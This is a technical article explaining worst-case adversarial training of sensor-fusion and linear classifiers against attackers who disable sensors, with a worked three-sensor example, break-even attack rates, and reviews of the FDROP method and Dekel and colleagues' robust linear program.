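# Training classifiers against sensor-disabling attacks, and what it costs in accuracy on normal inputs

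## Sensor-disabling attacks and the accuracy at stake

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as camera frames into "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Many classifiers combine readings from several sensors, and their published accuracy usually assumes that all the sensors work. In a sensor-disabling attack, the attacker removes the readings of some sensors, for example by jamming a radar, blinding a camera or cutting a cable, but cannot replace them with readings of their choice.

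One defence is to train the classifier on the sensor losses that hurt it most. This is a form of adversarial training, which researchers first developed for images with small malicious alterations. It is meant to make the classifier depend less on any sensor that an attacker can disable. But the sensor most worth attacking is often the most informative one, so a classifier that relies on it less may make more mistakes on normal inputs. How many more is mostly a question for experiment, but part of the answer follows from how one sets up the problem, as an example with three sensors shows.

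### How attackers disable sensors

Most of the documented attacks concern vehicles. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of vehicle security, distinguishes jamming, which stops a sensor from receiving its signal, from spoofing, which feeds it a false one, and also covers physical tampering. Jamming a GPS receiver hides the vehicle's position from its own computer. Spoofing a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses, can make it report objects that do not exist. The survey's tables list more attacks on cameras, lidar and radar than on any other part of the vehicle. It attributes this to two facts: these sensors face the outside world, where anyone with a transmitter or a lamp can reach them, and the vehicle's most safety-critical decisions depend on their output.

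*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and describes what each method requires. To make a radar miss an object by jamming, the attacker has to saturate it with a strong signal, and has to be fairly close because signals weaken with distance. Lasers, infrared lamps and strong light distort camera images. Electromagnetic interference aimed at a lidar's electronics can either manipulate the scan or switch the unit off. The same equipment may therefore be used to forge readings or to disable the sensor, and the two attacks differ in their effect on the readings.

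That effect matters a good deal for the defender. Suppose a classifier adds up its sensor readings with weights. Someone who can forge one reading at will can push the sum as far as they like in either direction, while someone who can only disable the sensor takes away its contribution and no more. Forging is also the harder job in practice: a false satellite signal has to match the genuine one in frequency, phase and timing. (Real attacks are messier than this division suggests. A dazzled camera still delivers an image, only a bad one, and the complete removal that most training experiments use is an idealisation.)

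Much of the research on adversarial training assumes a different attacker, who changes every part of the input slightly. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *Admissable*, doubt that this is the likelier threat to a robot. They study reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and reward, but the same doubt applies to classifiers. An attacker might well find it easier to destroy the few sensors the robot relies on most than to alter all of them slightly. They concede that a person would notice a blacked-out patch in a photograph, but few people watch the raw output of a joint sensor.

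Accidents disable sensors too. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robust methods for wireless sensing, lists ageing components and manufacturing faults alongside jamming among the things that can go wrong. A corroding connector is as likely to disable a useless sensor as a vital one, whereas an attacker who understands the classifier will target the vital one. Accidental failures can still cluster, because one failed power supply can disable a whole group of sensors.

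Redundancy is an obvious protection. A fusion model makes one prediction from several sensors or several modalities (types of input, such as images, text or lidar). Zhang and colleagues find that fusion weakens attacks on single sensors, since an object that an attacker has erased from the lidar scan may still be visible to the camera. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their review, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system with fusion. Fusion alone also doesn't help if the model relies on one sensor for most of its accuracy, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent that.

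### Measuring and training for the worst case

A mask lists which sensors are working and which are disabled for a given input. The attack budget, k, is the largest number of sensors the attacker can disable at once. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs with every sensor working. Random-loss accuracy is the average accuracy when sensors drop out at random. Worst-case accuracy is accuracy when the attacker picks the most harmful mask within the budget. This assumes the attacker knows the classifier well enough to find that mask.

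A classifier can be accurate on average when sensors fail at random and still be very inaccurate in the worst case. Suppose a classifier with 20 sensors is right 95% of the time if it loses any one of the first 19, and 50% of the time if it loses the last. Its accuracy averages 92.8% when one sensor is lost at random, but an attacker can reduce it to 50% by disabling the last sensor. Stahlhofen and colleagues found something similar when they trained simulated walking robots to cope with one missing observation. On the robot with the most observations (105, against 11 and 17 for the other two), the agent trained on uniformly random losses performed "catastrophically" once they removed the observation it needed most. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point with a more extreme example. If a system fails one time in a billion, a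 million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

Worst-case training aims at the worst mask directly. Write S for the set of disabled sensors, x with a superscript S for an input after the attacker has disabled them, f for the classifier with adjustable parameters θ, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Over N training examples the objective is

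$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{|S|\le k}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i^{S}),\,y_i\big)$$

For each example, training finds the mask that gives the current classifier its highest loss while removing at most k sensors. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these losses over the examples, and searches for the worst masks again because they change as the classifier changes. Carlini and colleagues define robustness to attacks in general the same way, as the average over inputs of the worst loss within a budget.

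For most attacks, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, since there are infinitely many ways to perturb an image slightly. Masks, however, are finite in number. If an attacker removes 4 of 8 sensors, there are 70 possible masks, and a computer can try them all. Allowing any number of removals up to 4 raises the count to 163. The count grows quickly with more sensors, and removing 10 of 30 gives about 30 million possibilities. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the worst mask, but neural networks require search or approximation. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the masks are blanked-out squares on an image, and two of them may apply together. An exhaustive search must therefore try 45 combinations on a coarse grid, or 666 on a finer one, for every training image. The paper's faster substitute is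 a greedy search, which finds the worst first mask, keeps it, and then finds the worst second one. The resulting pair is harmful but may not be the worst.

The objective has no separate term for clean accuracy. An input with every sensor working is one of the permitted cases, but it affects training only if it gives the highest loss, which it seldom will. Developers who care about accuracy on normal inputs can train on both clean and attacked inputs. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark on sensor failures, includes both in each batch of its adversarial training runs and tunes the proportion separately for each dataset.

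### Choices that change the problem

The formula above lets the attacker choose a fresh mask for every input. That suits an attacker with a jammer who watches the scene and switches targets, and it matches the attacker of Globerson and Roweis (2006), who, in the description given by *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020), sets a limited number of features to zero for each instance individually, in whatever way does most harm. Someone who cuts a cable in the garage has to live with one mask for the whole journey. For that attacker the maximum and the average change places:

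$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{|S|\le k}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i^{S}),\,y_i\big)$$

Stahlhofen and colleagues use this version, with a mask that stays fixed over the whole episode, because they say it models sensor failures and permanently lost sources of information. An attacker who can choose a new mask for each input can always do at least as much damage, since they could choose the same mask every time. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to score attacks example by example, which measures accuracy against this stronger attacker. That would be the wrong figure for the cut cable, where the mask stays fixed, so a published worst-case accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two attackers was used.

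Most classifiers expect a number for every sensor, so developers also have to replace a missing reading with some value, usually zero. If they have standardised the data so that each sensor averages zero, this is the same as filling in the average, as *Reliable Virtual Sensing* notes. On raw data, zero can be a bad choice. Zero degrees is a plausible temperature, for example, and a classifier will treat it as a measurement. A broken sensor may also stick at its maximum, and training on zeros does not prepare a classifier for that.

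A mask-aware classifier takes as input a mask showing which sensors are missing, and can change its rule accordingly. Stahlhofen and colleagues append the mask to the readings as a list of ones and zeros that marks the missing entries. A neural network can learn to switch its behaviour based on this list, but in a plain weighted sum the extra inputs only shift the threshold and leave the weights on the remaining sensors unchanged.

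Wang and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, between adaptive designs, which change their decision as conditions change, and robust designs, which use one decision for all conditions. They give the example of driving in fog. An adaptive driver senses how thick the fog is and adjusts the lights, while a robust driver goes slowly whatever the fog is like and so arrives late even on clear days. Adaptation requires up-to-date knowledge of the conditions, and without it only the robust strategy is available.

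### A three-sensor example

Let the correct label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Sensor 1 reads y + n, where n is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sensor 2 reads n alone. Sensor 3 reads y + m, where m is independent noise from the same distribution as n. The attacker disables one sensor, which then reads 0 for every input. The classifier multiplies each reading by a fixed weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total.

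Sensor 2 carries no information about the label, but subtracting it removes the noise from sensor 1. Weights of (1, −1, 0) give (y + n) − n = y, which is always correct. If the attacker disables sensor 1, the total becomes −n, which is unrelated to y, and accuracy falls to chance, 50%.

Weights of (1, −0.5, 1) use sensor 3 and rely less on the subtraction. With all sensors working, the total is 2y + 0.5n + m. The combined noise has variance 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118. The prediction is wrong only when this noise exceeds 2 in the wrong direction, which gives a clean accuracy of 96.3%. Without sensor 1, the total is y − 0.5n + m. The noise is just as large but the signal is half as strong, so accuracy falls to 81.4%. Weights of (1, 0, 1) ignore sensor 2 and give 92.1% clean accuracy and 84.1% in the worst case. The other cases are calculated the same way.

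| Rule | Clean | Sensor 1 off | Sensor 2 off | Sensor 3 off | Worst case | One random sensor off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1, 0) | 100% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 100% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| (1, −0.5, 1) | 96.3% | 81.4% | 92.1% | 97.7% | 81.4% | 90.4% |
| (1, 0, 1) | 92.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| Mask-aware, one rule per mask | 100% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 100% | 84.1% | 92.1% |

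Among the fixed rules, each gain in worst-case accuracy comes with a loss of clean accuracy. The ranking is different in the column for random losses, where (1, −0.5, 1) beats (1, 0, 1). A developer who trained and tested only with random sensor dropout, an alternative that takes less compute than worst-case training, would therefore have no reason to switch to the rule that does best against an attacker.

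The mask-aware classifier in the last row shows where the trade-off comes from, because it knows which sensor is missing and changes its weights accordingly. It uses (1, −1, 0) when all sensors work or sensor 3 is missing, sensor 3 alone when sensor 1 is missing, and the sum of sensors 1 and 3 when sensor 2 is missing. It matches both the best clean accuracy and the best worst-case accuracy in the table.

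A fixed rule cannot do this, because the best weight for sensor 2 depends on whether sensor 1 is working. When every sensor works, the noise in sensor 1 cancels only if the weight on sensor 2 is exactly minus the weight on sensor 1. When sensor 1 is disabled, sensor 2 contributes only noise, so its best weight is 0. A fixed rule must use the same weight in both cases. To reach the full 84.1% without sensor 1, it must give sensor 2 a weight of 0, and then no weighting of the other two sensors exceeds 92.1% accuracy on clean inputs. Such a rule therefore loses 7.9 points of clean accuracy, which better training would not recover.

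In this example, a classifier that knows the mask can be robust without losing accuracy on normal inputs. Its accuracy still falls from 100% to 84.1% under attack, because with sensor 1 disabled, only sensor 3 carries information about the label, and no classifier can exceed 84.1% using sensor 3 alone.

*A primer on linear classification with missing data* (Reyero Lobo, Ayme and colleagues, 2024) studies two classes whose readings follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread and different means. It proves that if the pattern of missing readings is unrelated to the data, the best possible classifier uses a separate linear rule for each mask. Filling in a constant and applying one linear rule is optimal for every choice of class means only if the sensors are uncorrelated within each class (the proof assumes at least three sensors). In the example here, sensors 1 and 2 share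 the noise n, so they are perfectly correlated. The theorem's formula requires noise that is not perfectly shared, which makes the example a limiting case, but the lesson is the same. A fixed linear rule is likely to lose the most accuracy where sensors work by correcting each other.

Accuracy also depends on when the attacker chooses the mask and what a disabled sensor reads. If the attacker picks a mask for each input after seeing it, the rule (1, 0, 1) is right only when sensors 1 and 3 would each give the right answer alone, so its accuracy falls from 84.1% to 70.8%. The rule (1, −1, 0) drops to 34.1%, worse than guessing. A mask-aware classifier can still achieve 84.1%, with clean accuracy at 100%, if it uses sensor 3 alone whenever sensor 1 or 2 is missing. The attacker then gains nothing by switching between sensors 1 and 2, since the classifier makes the same mistakes in both cases.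 If the attacker is again limited to a single mask, but a disabled sensor 1 sticks at 3 instead of 0, the rule (1, 0, 1) adds 3 to every total, calls nearly everything positive, and is right 51.1% of the time.

In practice, a mask-aware classifier needs a trustworthy mask. In the example, the mask is easy to infer because a working sensor almost never reads exactly 0, but a jammed radar that returns plausible-looking noise can't be detected this way. The classifier also needs enough data to learn a separate rule for each mask, and with 8 sensors and up to 4 removals there would be 163 rules. Each rule must also be the right type of model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that if logistic regression, a standard linear model of class probabilities, correctly describes the complete data, then under fairly mild assumptions (mainly that the inputs are independent of one another) it cannot also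 correctly describe the data with a sensor missing, unless that sensor was irrelevant.

### The break-even attack rate

Where a fixed rule is all one has, the question becomes how often attacks must happen before robustness is worth its cost. Let p be the share of inputs under attack. Compare a standard model with a robust one, and call the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up c and the worst-case accuracy that it gains g. Over all inputs, the robust model loses c on the fraction 1 − p that nobody attacks and gains g on the fraction p that somebody does. It is right more often overall when pg is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

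$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even attack rate: the clean loss divided by the sum of the clean loss and the gain under attack.

Moving from (1, −1, 0) to (1, −0.5, 1) lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by 31.4 points, so the break-even attack rate is 3.7 / 35.1, or about 10.5%. At that rate both rules are right about 94.8% of the time. Moving further to (1, 0, 1) lowers clean accuracy by another 4.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 2.7, so it helps only if more than about 61% of inputs are under attack. Very few systems are attacked that often, so (1, 0, 1) is a poor choice for most purposes, even though it has the best worst-case accuracy, which is what pure worst-case training optimizes. The mask-aware classifier loses no clean accuracy, so it comes out ahead at any attack rate above zero.

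Even 10.5% is a high attack rate for most systems. Carlini and colleagues write that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when an attack is very unlikely and an error on an attacked input is not especially harmful. The formula counts every mistake equally, but a car that misses a pedestrian because someone has blinded its camera makes a more serious mistake than one that brakes for a plastic bag. If an error under attack is r times as harmful as an ordinary one, the gain counts r times and the break-even rate becomes c / (c + rg). With r at 10, the step from (1, −1, 0) to (1, −0.5, 1) is worthwhile once about 1.2% of inputs are under attack.

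The attack rate is the hardest of these quantities to know in advance, and it may depend on the classifier. A classifier whose accuracy falls to 50% when it loses one sensor may attract more attackers than one whose accuracy falls to 81.4%, because attackers favor targets where attacks work. An attack rate estimated from one classifier may therefore not apply to the other.

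## Support vector machines trained against deleted features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) developed an early version of worst-case training for missing inputs, partly to handle sensor failure. Pixels in a face-recognition camera may die over time, and a classifier that relies too heavily on one of them will lose accuracy when it fails. The paper's other main example was spam, where a word such as "hurricane" may be an excellent sign of junk mail one month and absent the next. A developer cannot know in advance which inputs will disappear, and they may not disappear at random, so Globerson and Roweis prepared for the loss of whichever inputs would hurt accuracy most.

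The FDROP method applies only to linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs. This limits its use, but it means that a computer can find the worst mask exactly and with very little computation.

### The hinge loss and the worst mask

FDROP modifies the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training classifiers. A linear SVM gives each input x_j (a "feature") a weight w_j and predicts the sign of the total, w·x. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the product y w·x is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the total moves further from the decision threshold. This product is called the margin. The SVM's loss on one example, the hinge loss, is

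$$L=\max\big(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x\big)$$

The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. A wrong prediction has a margin of zero or less, and so a loss of at least 1, which means the average hinge loss is never lower than the error rate. Training minimises ½‖w‖², a penalty on large weights, plus a constant C times the sum of the losses. The penalty already discourages the SVM from relying on a single feature, but it does so in the same way whichever features matter for the task.

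Deleting a feature means setting it to zero. The margin is a sum with one term, y w_j x_j, for each feature, so deleting feature j lowers the margin by exactly that term. An attacker who can delete K features does the most damage by removing the K largest terms. There are more than 10^79 ways to delete 50 pixels from a 784-pixel image, but sorting the terms once finds the worst set without trying the others. This works because the damage from losing one feature does not depend on which others are missing, unlike in a neural network.

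If s is the sum of the K largest terms, the worst-case loss is max(0, 1 − y w·x + s). FDROP minimises the total of these losses plus the usual penalty. Apart from the penalty, this is the first of the two training objectives given earlier, in which the attacker picks a mask separately for each input.

Suppose an attacker can delete one feature from the input x = (1, 1, 1), which has label +1. Weights of (1.2, 0.1, 0.1) give a margin of 1.4 on the clean input, and weights of (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) give 2.1, so both have zero loss. Their squared penalties are almost equal, at 0.730 and 0.735, so the ordinary SVM objective is very slightly lower for the first set. The worst deletion for the first set is the first feature, which cuts the margin to 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.8, though the predicted label is still right. Deleting any one feature leaves the second set with a margin of 1.4 and no loss.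 With C at 1, the FDROP objective is therefore 1.53 for the first set and 0.735 for the second. The squared penalty hardly distinguishes the two sets, and *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) later capped every weight instead, as part of a linear program.

Training on this single example would produce neither set of weights. An ordinary SVM with C at 1 would set each weight to one third, which gives a margin of 1, and losing any feature would then produce a loss of one third. FDROP would set each weight to one half, so that two surviving features still add up to 1. It spreads the weight and also makes the total large enough to allow for a missing feature.

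### Turning the problem into a quadratic program

The training problem still has a maximum inside a minimum, because the weights determine which K terms are largest. Globerson and Roweis removed the inner maximum in two steps.

They first allowed the attacker to delete fractions of a feature, as long as the fractions add up to K. This gives the attacker nothing extra, since moving a fraction of a deletion from a smaller term to a larger one never reduces the damage. The attacker's problem is now a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear, and every linear program has a dual, a mirror-image problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is a minimisation:

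$$s=\min_{z,\,v}\;Kz+\sum_j v_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_j\ge 0,\;\; z+v_j\ge y\,w_jx_j$$

We can think of z as a cutoff and v_j as the amount by which term j exceeds it. When z equals the Kth largest term, the expression reaches its minimum, the sum of the K largest terms. For the weights (1.2, 0.1, 0.1) and K = 1, a cutoff of 1.2 gives the minimum of 1.2. A cutoff of 0.1 also gives 1.2 (0.1 + 1.1), and a cutoff of 0 gives 1.4.

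The outer problem is a minimisation as well, so a solver can choose the weights, cutoffs and excesses all at once. With i numbering the n training examples and ξ_i standing for the worst-case loss on example i, the whole problem is

$$\min_{w,\xi,z,v}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge 1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+Kz_i+\sum_j v_{ij},\quad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_i\,w_jx_{ij},\quad \xi_i,\,v_{ij}\ge 0$$

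This is a quadratic program, with squared terms in the objective and linear constraints. It is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. (The equations make the attacker delete exactly K features, although the text speaks of "up to K". The two differ only when an input has fewer than K features that the attacker can delete without helping the classifier.)

The exact solution takes a lot of computation because it has one v for every feature of every example. With n examples and d features, the number of variables is of order n times d, while an ordinary SVM has about n + d. For 100 images of 784 pixels, that is 78,400 variables, compared with 884 for an ordinary SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered the program feasible with n and d around a thousand. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues estimated that the full MNIST collection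 of handwritten digits would require about 10^7 variables and called a program of that size impractical.

Globerson and Roweis, with Choon Hui Teo and Alex Smola, later developed a faster method that avoids the large program, described in a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008). Each round finds the worst mask for every example under the current weights, uses those masks to build a linear lower bound on the total loss, and picks new weights that minimise all the bounds found so far together with the penalty. The method usually needs a few hundred rounds at most, and each round takes time and memory proportional to n times d. Adversarial training of neural networks alternates between attack and update in a similar way, but here the attack is exact and the procedure provably converges to the optimum.

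The method does not extend easily to non-linear SVMs, because they usually rely on kernels, functions that compare whole inputs, and deleting a feature changes the kernel. The 2006 paper left this problem open. FDROP also produces a single fixed rule that adds up whatever features remain, so it cannot do what the mask-aware classifier did in the three-sensor example.

### Deleting the same features from every input

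Globerson and Roweis also considered an attacker who must delete the same K features from every input, as when someone cuts a cable before the journey. For any one set of deleted features, the total loss is a convex function of the weights. The attacker picks the set with the highest total loss, and the maximum of several convex functions is convex, so any local minimum of this training problem is a global minimum too.

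It is nevertheless harder to solve, because sorting no longer finds the worst mask. Deleting a feature may hurt some inputs and help others, and an input adds nothing to the loss until its margin falls below 1. How much one deletion helps the attacker therefore depends on the other deletions. The authors knew of no efficient alternative to trying every mask, and their experiments often needed K of around 10, which means about 2 × 10^22 masks for 784 pixels.

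Many real sensor systems have few enough masks to try them all, as in the earlier case of eight sensors. If each sensor supplies many features, the developer can group them and add up their terms to get the sensor's contribution, and FDROP can be derived in the same way. The version with a fixed mask may then be the better choice for a cut cable. FDROP would also be safe there, but it would guard against attacks that cannot happen, which might reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

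### Tests on artificial data and handwritten digits

The first experiment used artificial data with 20 features. The rule that generated the labels gave feature 1 a weight of 5 and each of the other 19 a weight of −2, so most learning methods would rely heavily on feature 1. Globerson and Roweis compared an ordinary SVM with FDROP at K = 1, setting feature 1 to zero at test time with a probability that they raised from 0 to 1. The SVM's error rose with the probability of deletion, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. All the errors in their plot lie between about 20% and 30%.

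This is the paper's closest test to an attack on a chosen sensor, but it isn't a worst-case test. On some inputs feature 1 points towards the wrong label, so deleting it helps the classifier, and a real attacker would have deleted a different feature. The constant error also suggests a drawback, because a classifier that makes about as many mistakes with its most informative feature as without it must gain very little from that feature on clean inputs.

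The digit experiments used 12 pairs of MNIST digits, such as 4 and 9, on which an ordinary SVM made more than 5% errors. For each pair, a classifier was trained on 50 undamaged images per digit and tested on 300 images with 0 to 150 pixels deleted, in steps of 25, and this was repeated with 20 random draws of the data. As more pixels were deleted, errors rose from roughly 10% to somewhere below 40% for both the ordinary SVM and FDROP, but more slowly for FDROP.

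The deletions in this test were random, as the paper notes when explaining why the best K was smaller than the number of deleted pixels. Random deletion does little damage to a linear classifier. Losing 50 of 784 pixels at random removes about 6% of the weighted sum on average, and many of the deletions change nothing because most of each image in MNIST's usual format is background that is already zero. By contrast, the three worst-case masks illustrated in the paper, each deleting 50 pixels, make a five look like a three, an eight like a five and a nine like a seven. Measuring accuracy under such masks would have taken one sort per test image, but the paper reports accuracy only under random deletion.

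Another problem is that the paper selects K separately for each pair of digits and each number of deleted pixels, using 200 held-out images with the same amount of damage as the test images. The best K rose from roughly 10 to roughly 20 as the damage increased. Each point on the FDROP curve therefore belongs to a different set of classifiers, tuned to an amount of damage that the developer knew in advance. The SVM's settings came from the same damaged images, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. But the curve doesn't show how a classifier with a single K, chosen before deployment, would perform on undamaged images. The paper plots error against K only for the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels missing.

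The training sets were also tiny, with 100 images for 784 weights. Globerson and Roweis chose small sets deliberately, because most methods overfit them by learning accidents of the training examples. Anything that spreads the weight can help then, whether or not there is an attacker. van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, later trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images and found FDROP's improvement over the ordinary hinge loss "relatively modest". They too deleted pixels at random and tuned for each level of damage, so their result doesn't show how well FDROP works against an attacker. They considered attackers much rarer in practice than random loss. In a similar test, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines*, found that an SVM trained on random deletions beat FDROP once more than 10% of the pixels were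 missing.

### Spam, and gains with nothing deleted

Both spam experiments used 50 emails for training, 200 for tuning and 300 for testing. On SpamBase, a public set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, FDROP made fewer errors than the SVM even with no features deleted. The paper offers two possible explanations but doesn't test them: the data may change over time, or the SVM may overfit because there are so few examples for the number of features. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, described by 185 terms, FDROP did better than the SVM with up to 20 terms deleted. Beyond that, neither method did better than labelling every email with the more common class.

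The later chapter in the book by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues has a much larger test, with 4,000 training emails, 7,500 test emails and a vocabulary of 206,908 words. With nothing deleted from the test emails, the SVM classified 77.20% of them correctly and FDROP 86.63%, with K set to 14 on a separate tuning set. Teo and colleagues prepared the same data differently and found a gain of similar size, from 74.75% to 81.73%. If these figures measured the effect of robustness on normal accuracy, that effect would be positive and FDROP would be worth using at any attack rate.

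However, the training emails all came from one inbox and the test emails from three others. Words that indicate spam in the first inbox may rarely occur in the others, so to some extent the test emails were already missing features before any attack. The gain matters to anyone who runs a spam filter, but it is weak evidence about a sensor system whose normal inputs resemble its training data.

The chapter concedes that FDROP's attacker may be "too strong", and that the method may do worse than an ordinary SVM if no features go missing or if there is plenty of training data. It proposes using tuning data to choose K, with K = 0 as an option, which makes FDROP an ordinary SVM. That is reasonable for spam, where recent mail shows what the filter will face. But a developer worried about radar jamming usually has tuning data without jamming, and choosing K by accuracy on those data could easily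 remove the protection.

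## Features of unequal importance, tested against a real adversary

Globerson and Roweis trained FDROP to withstand an attacker but tested it only on random deletions. In a 2008 conference paper, Dekel and Shamir instead deleted the features that mattered most for each test input, and in a longer version with Xiao they tested FDROP against the same attack. Dekel and colleagues also changed the attack budget to account for features of unequal importance and limited the weight a classifier can give to any one feature.

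### A price for each feature

The budget k counts sensors, as if all were equally hard to disable. Dekel and colleagues instead give each feature j a value v_j and let the attacker delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N. (This v_j is unrelated to the excesses in FDROP's quadratic program.) If every v_j is 1, N is the same as k. The attacker knows the classifier and picks a new set for every input. Deleted features are set to zero.

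Suppose a car has a radar with a value of 8 and two cameras with a value of 5 each, and N is 10. The attacker can disable the radar alone or both cameras, but not the radar and a camera, whose values add up to 13.

The papers treat v_j as a prior estimate of how informative a feature is, not how hard it is to attack. Informative features are also harder to attack if developers protect their best sensors, and the longer version suggests using more fault-tolerant sensors for the important pixels of an image. Without that protection, an informative sensor may be as easy to jam as a useless one, and giving it a high value would mean ignoring the attack that matters most.

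### From exponentially many constraints to a manageable number

Write J for a set of features that survives an attack and V(J) for its total value. Let P be the value of all the features together minus N, which is the least that can survive. With n training examples, a threshold term b and a cap B on the size of every weight, the training problem is

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i$$

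$$\text{subject to}\quad y_i\Big(b+\sum_{j\in J}w_jx_{ij}\Big)\ge\frac{V(J)}{P}-\xi_i\;\text{ for every possible } J,\quad \xi_i\ge0,\quad |w_j|\le B$$

FDROP's quadratic program requires a margin of 1 after the worst deletion, while in this linear program the required margin rises with the total value of the surviving features. In the car, P is 18 − 10 = 8. The classifier needs a margin of 1 when both cameras are off, 1.25 when the radar is off, and 2.25 when everything works. If each sensor reads +1 on an input with label +1, weights of 1 for the radar and 0.625 for each camera meet all these requirements exactly. Inputs with every sensor working can therefore affect training even when the attacker could lower the margin by disabling sensors.

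The number of constraints makes the problem hard, because each training example needs one for every set J of deleted features. With 57 features, all of value 1, there are about 36 million ways to delete exactly six.

Dekel and colleagues get round this much as FDROP did, by letting the attacker delete fractions of features and replacing the attacker's problem with its dual. For each example they introduce a cutoff λ_i, measured per unit of value, and for each feature a shortfall α_ij. These constraints replace the exponentially long list:

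$$P\lambda_i-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}+y_ib\ge-\xi_i,\qquad y_iw_jx_{ij}-\frac{v_j}{P}\ge\lambda_iv_j-\alpha_{ij},\qquad \lambda_i,\,\alpha_{ij}\ge0$$

The attacker keeps the features that contribute least per unit of value, and α_ij measures how far each kept feature falls below the cutoff. The numbers of variables and constraints are now proportional to the number of examples times the number of features.

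When every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, being able to delete fractions of features doesn't help the attacker, and the two programs have the same solution. With other values, the solutions can differ. In the car example, an attacker who can delete fractions can disable the radar and use the remaining 2 units to delete two fifths of a camera. The smaller program therefore models an attacker slightly stronger than the real one. Its optimal loss is never below the original program's, and for suitably scaled inputs it is at most B higher. That bound is tight if B is 0.1 but loose if B is 1, because a wrong prediction incurs a loss of 1.

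### Capping the largest weight

Capping the absolute value of each weight at B, known as L-infinity regularisation, limits how much a classifier's margin can fall when any one feature is deleted. If readings lie between −1 and 1 and B is 0.1, deleting ten features lowers the margin by at most 1, whichever ten the attacker picks. The standard SVM penalty on squared weights gives no such guarantee. If one feature equals the correct label, an SVM is likely to put most of its weight on that feature.

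A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights makes a classifier more vulnerable, because it tends to produce sparse classifiers, in which most weights are zero. Engineers often like these because they are fast and easy to interpret. But if only three weights are non-zero, an attacker can disable the classifier by deleting those three features, however many others were available.

The cap makes the classifier depend on having many useful features. If B is 0.1 and readings are no larger than 1, a margin of 1 requires at least ten surviving features that support the right answer, ignoring the threshold term. Dekel and colleagues call redundancy a "necessary prerequisite" for their approach. If only two or three features are informative, the cap can force the classifier to give weight to worse ones.

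*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general reason for penalising the largest weight. It draws on a theorem that, under mild conditions, training an SVM against the worst changes of limited total size is equivalent to ordinary training with a particular penalty on the weights. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the matching penalty is on the largest weight. An attacker who can make one unit of change does the most damage by applying it all to the feature with the largest weight, and the damage equals the size of that weight.

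The experiments covered spam emails described by 200 words and PDF files described by 114 keywords. As the attacker changed more features, the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. The attacker could add or remove words in the spam test but could only add keywords in the PDF test. The results therefore support the penalty as a defense against changes to a few features, but not specifically against deletion.

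### A faster version

The linear program needs a lot of memory. Even with a purpose-built solver, training on MNIST required a server with 16 GB. Dekel and colleagues therefore adapted the Perceptron, which goes through the training examples one at a time. For each example, the attacker first deletes the set of features whose removal does the most harm. If the resulting hinge loss is above zero, the algorithm moves the weights of the surviving features towards the correct answer and cuts back any weight that exceeds the cap. The final classifier is the average of all the weight vectors produced during training.

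The Perceptron's average loss during training exceeds that of the best fixed classifier under the same cap, but the gap halves whenever the number of examples quadruples. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of examples. In the 2008 paper, its speed seems to come "at the price of accuracy", which the longer version softens to "a small accuracy penalty", but neither gives a figure. In the longer version, the linear program is more accurate when features are deleted, and the Perceptron is better when noise replaces them.

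### Two copies of the answer

In a deliberately simple first experiment, Dekel and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features that separated the two classes perfectly. They then flipped each label with probability 0.2, so no classifier using only those features could have an error rate much below 20%. Next, they added two copies of the label as features. Each ordinary feature had a value of 1 and each copy a value of 10, and N was 20, just enough to delete both copies.

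| Copies of the label removed | Error of ordinary SVM | Error of robust linear program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.477 | 0.22 |

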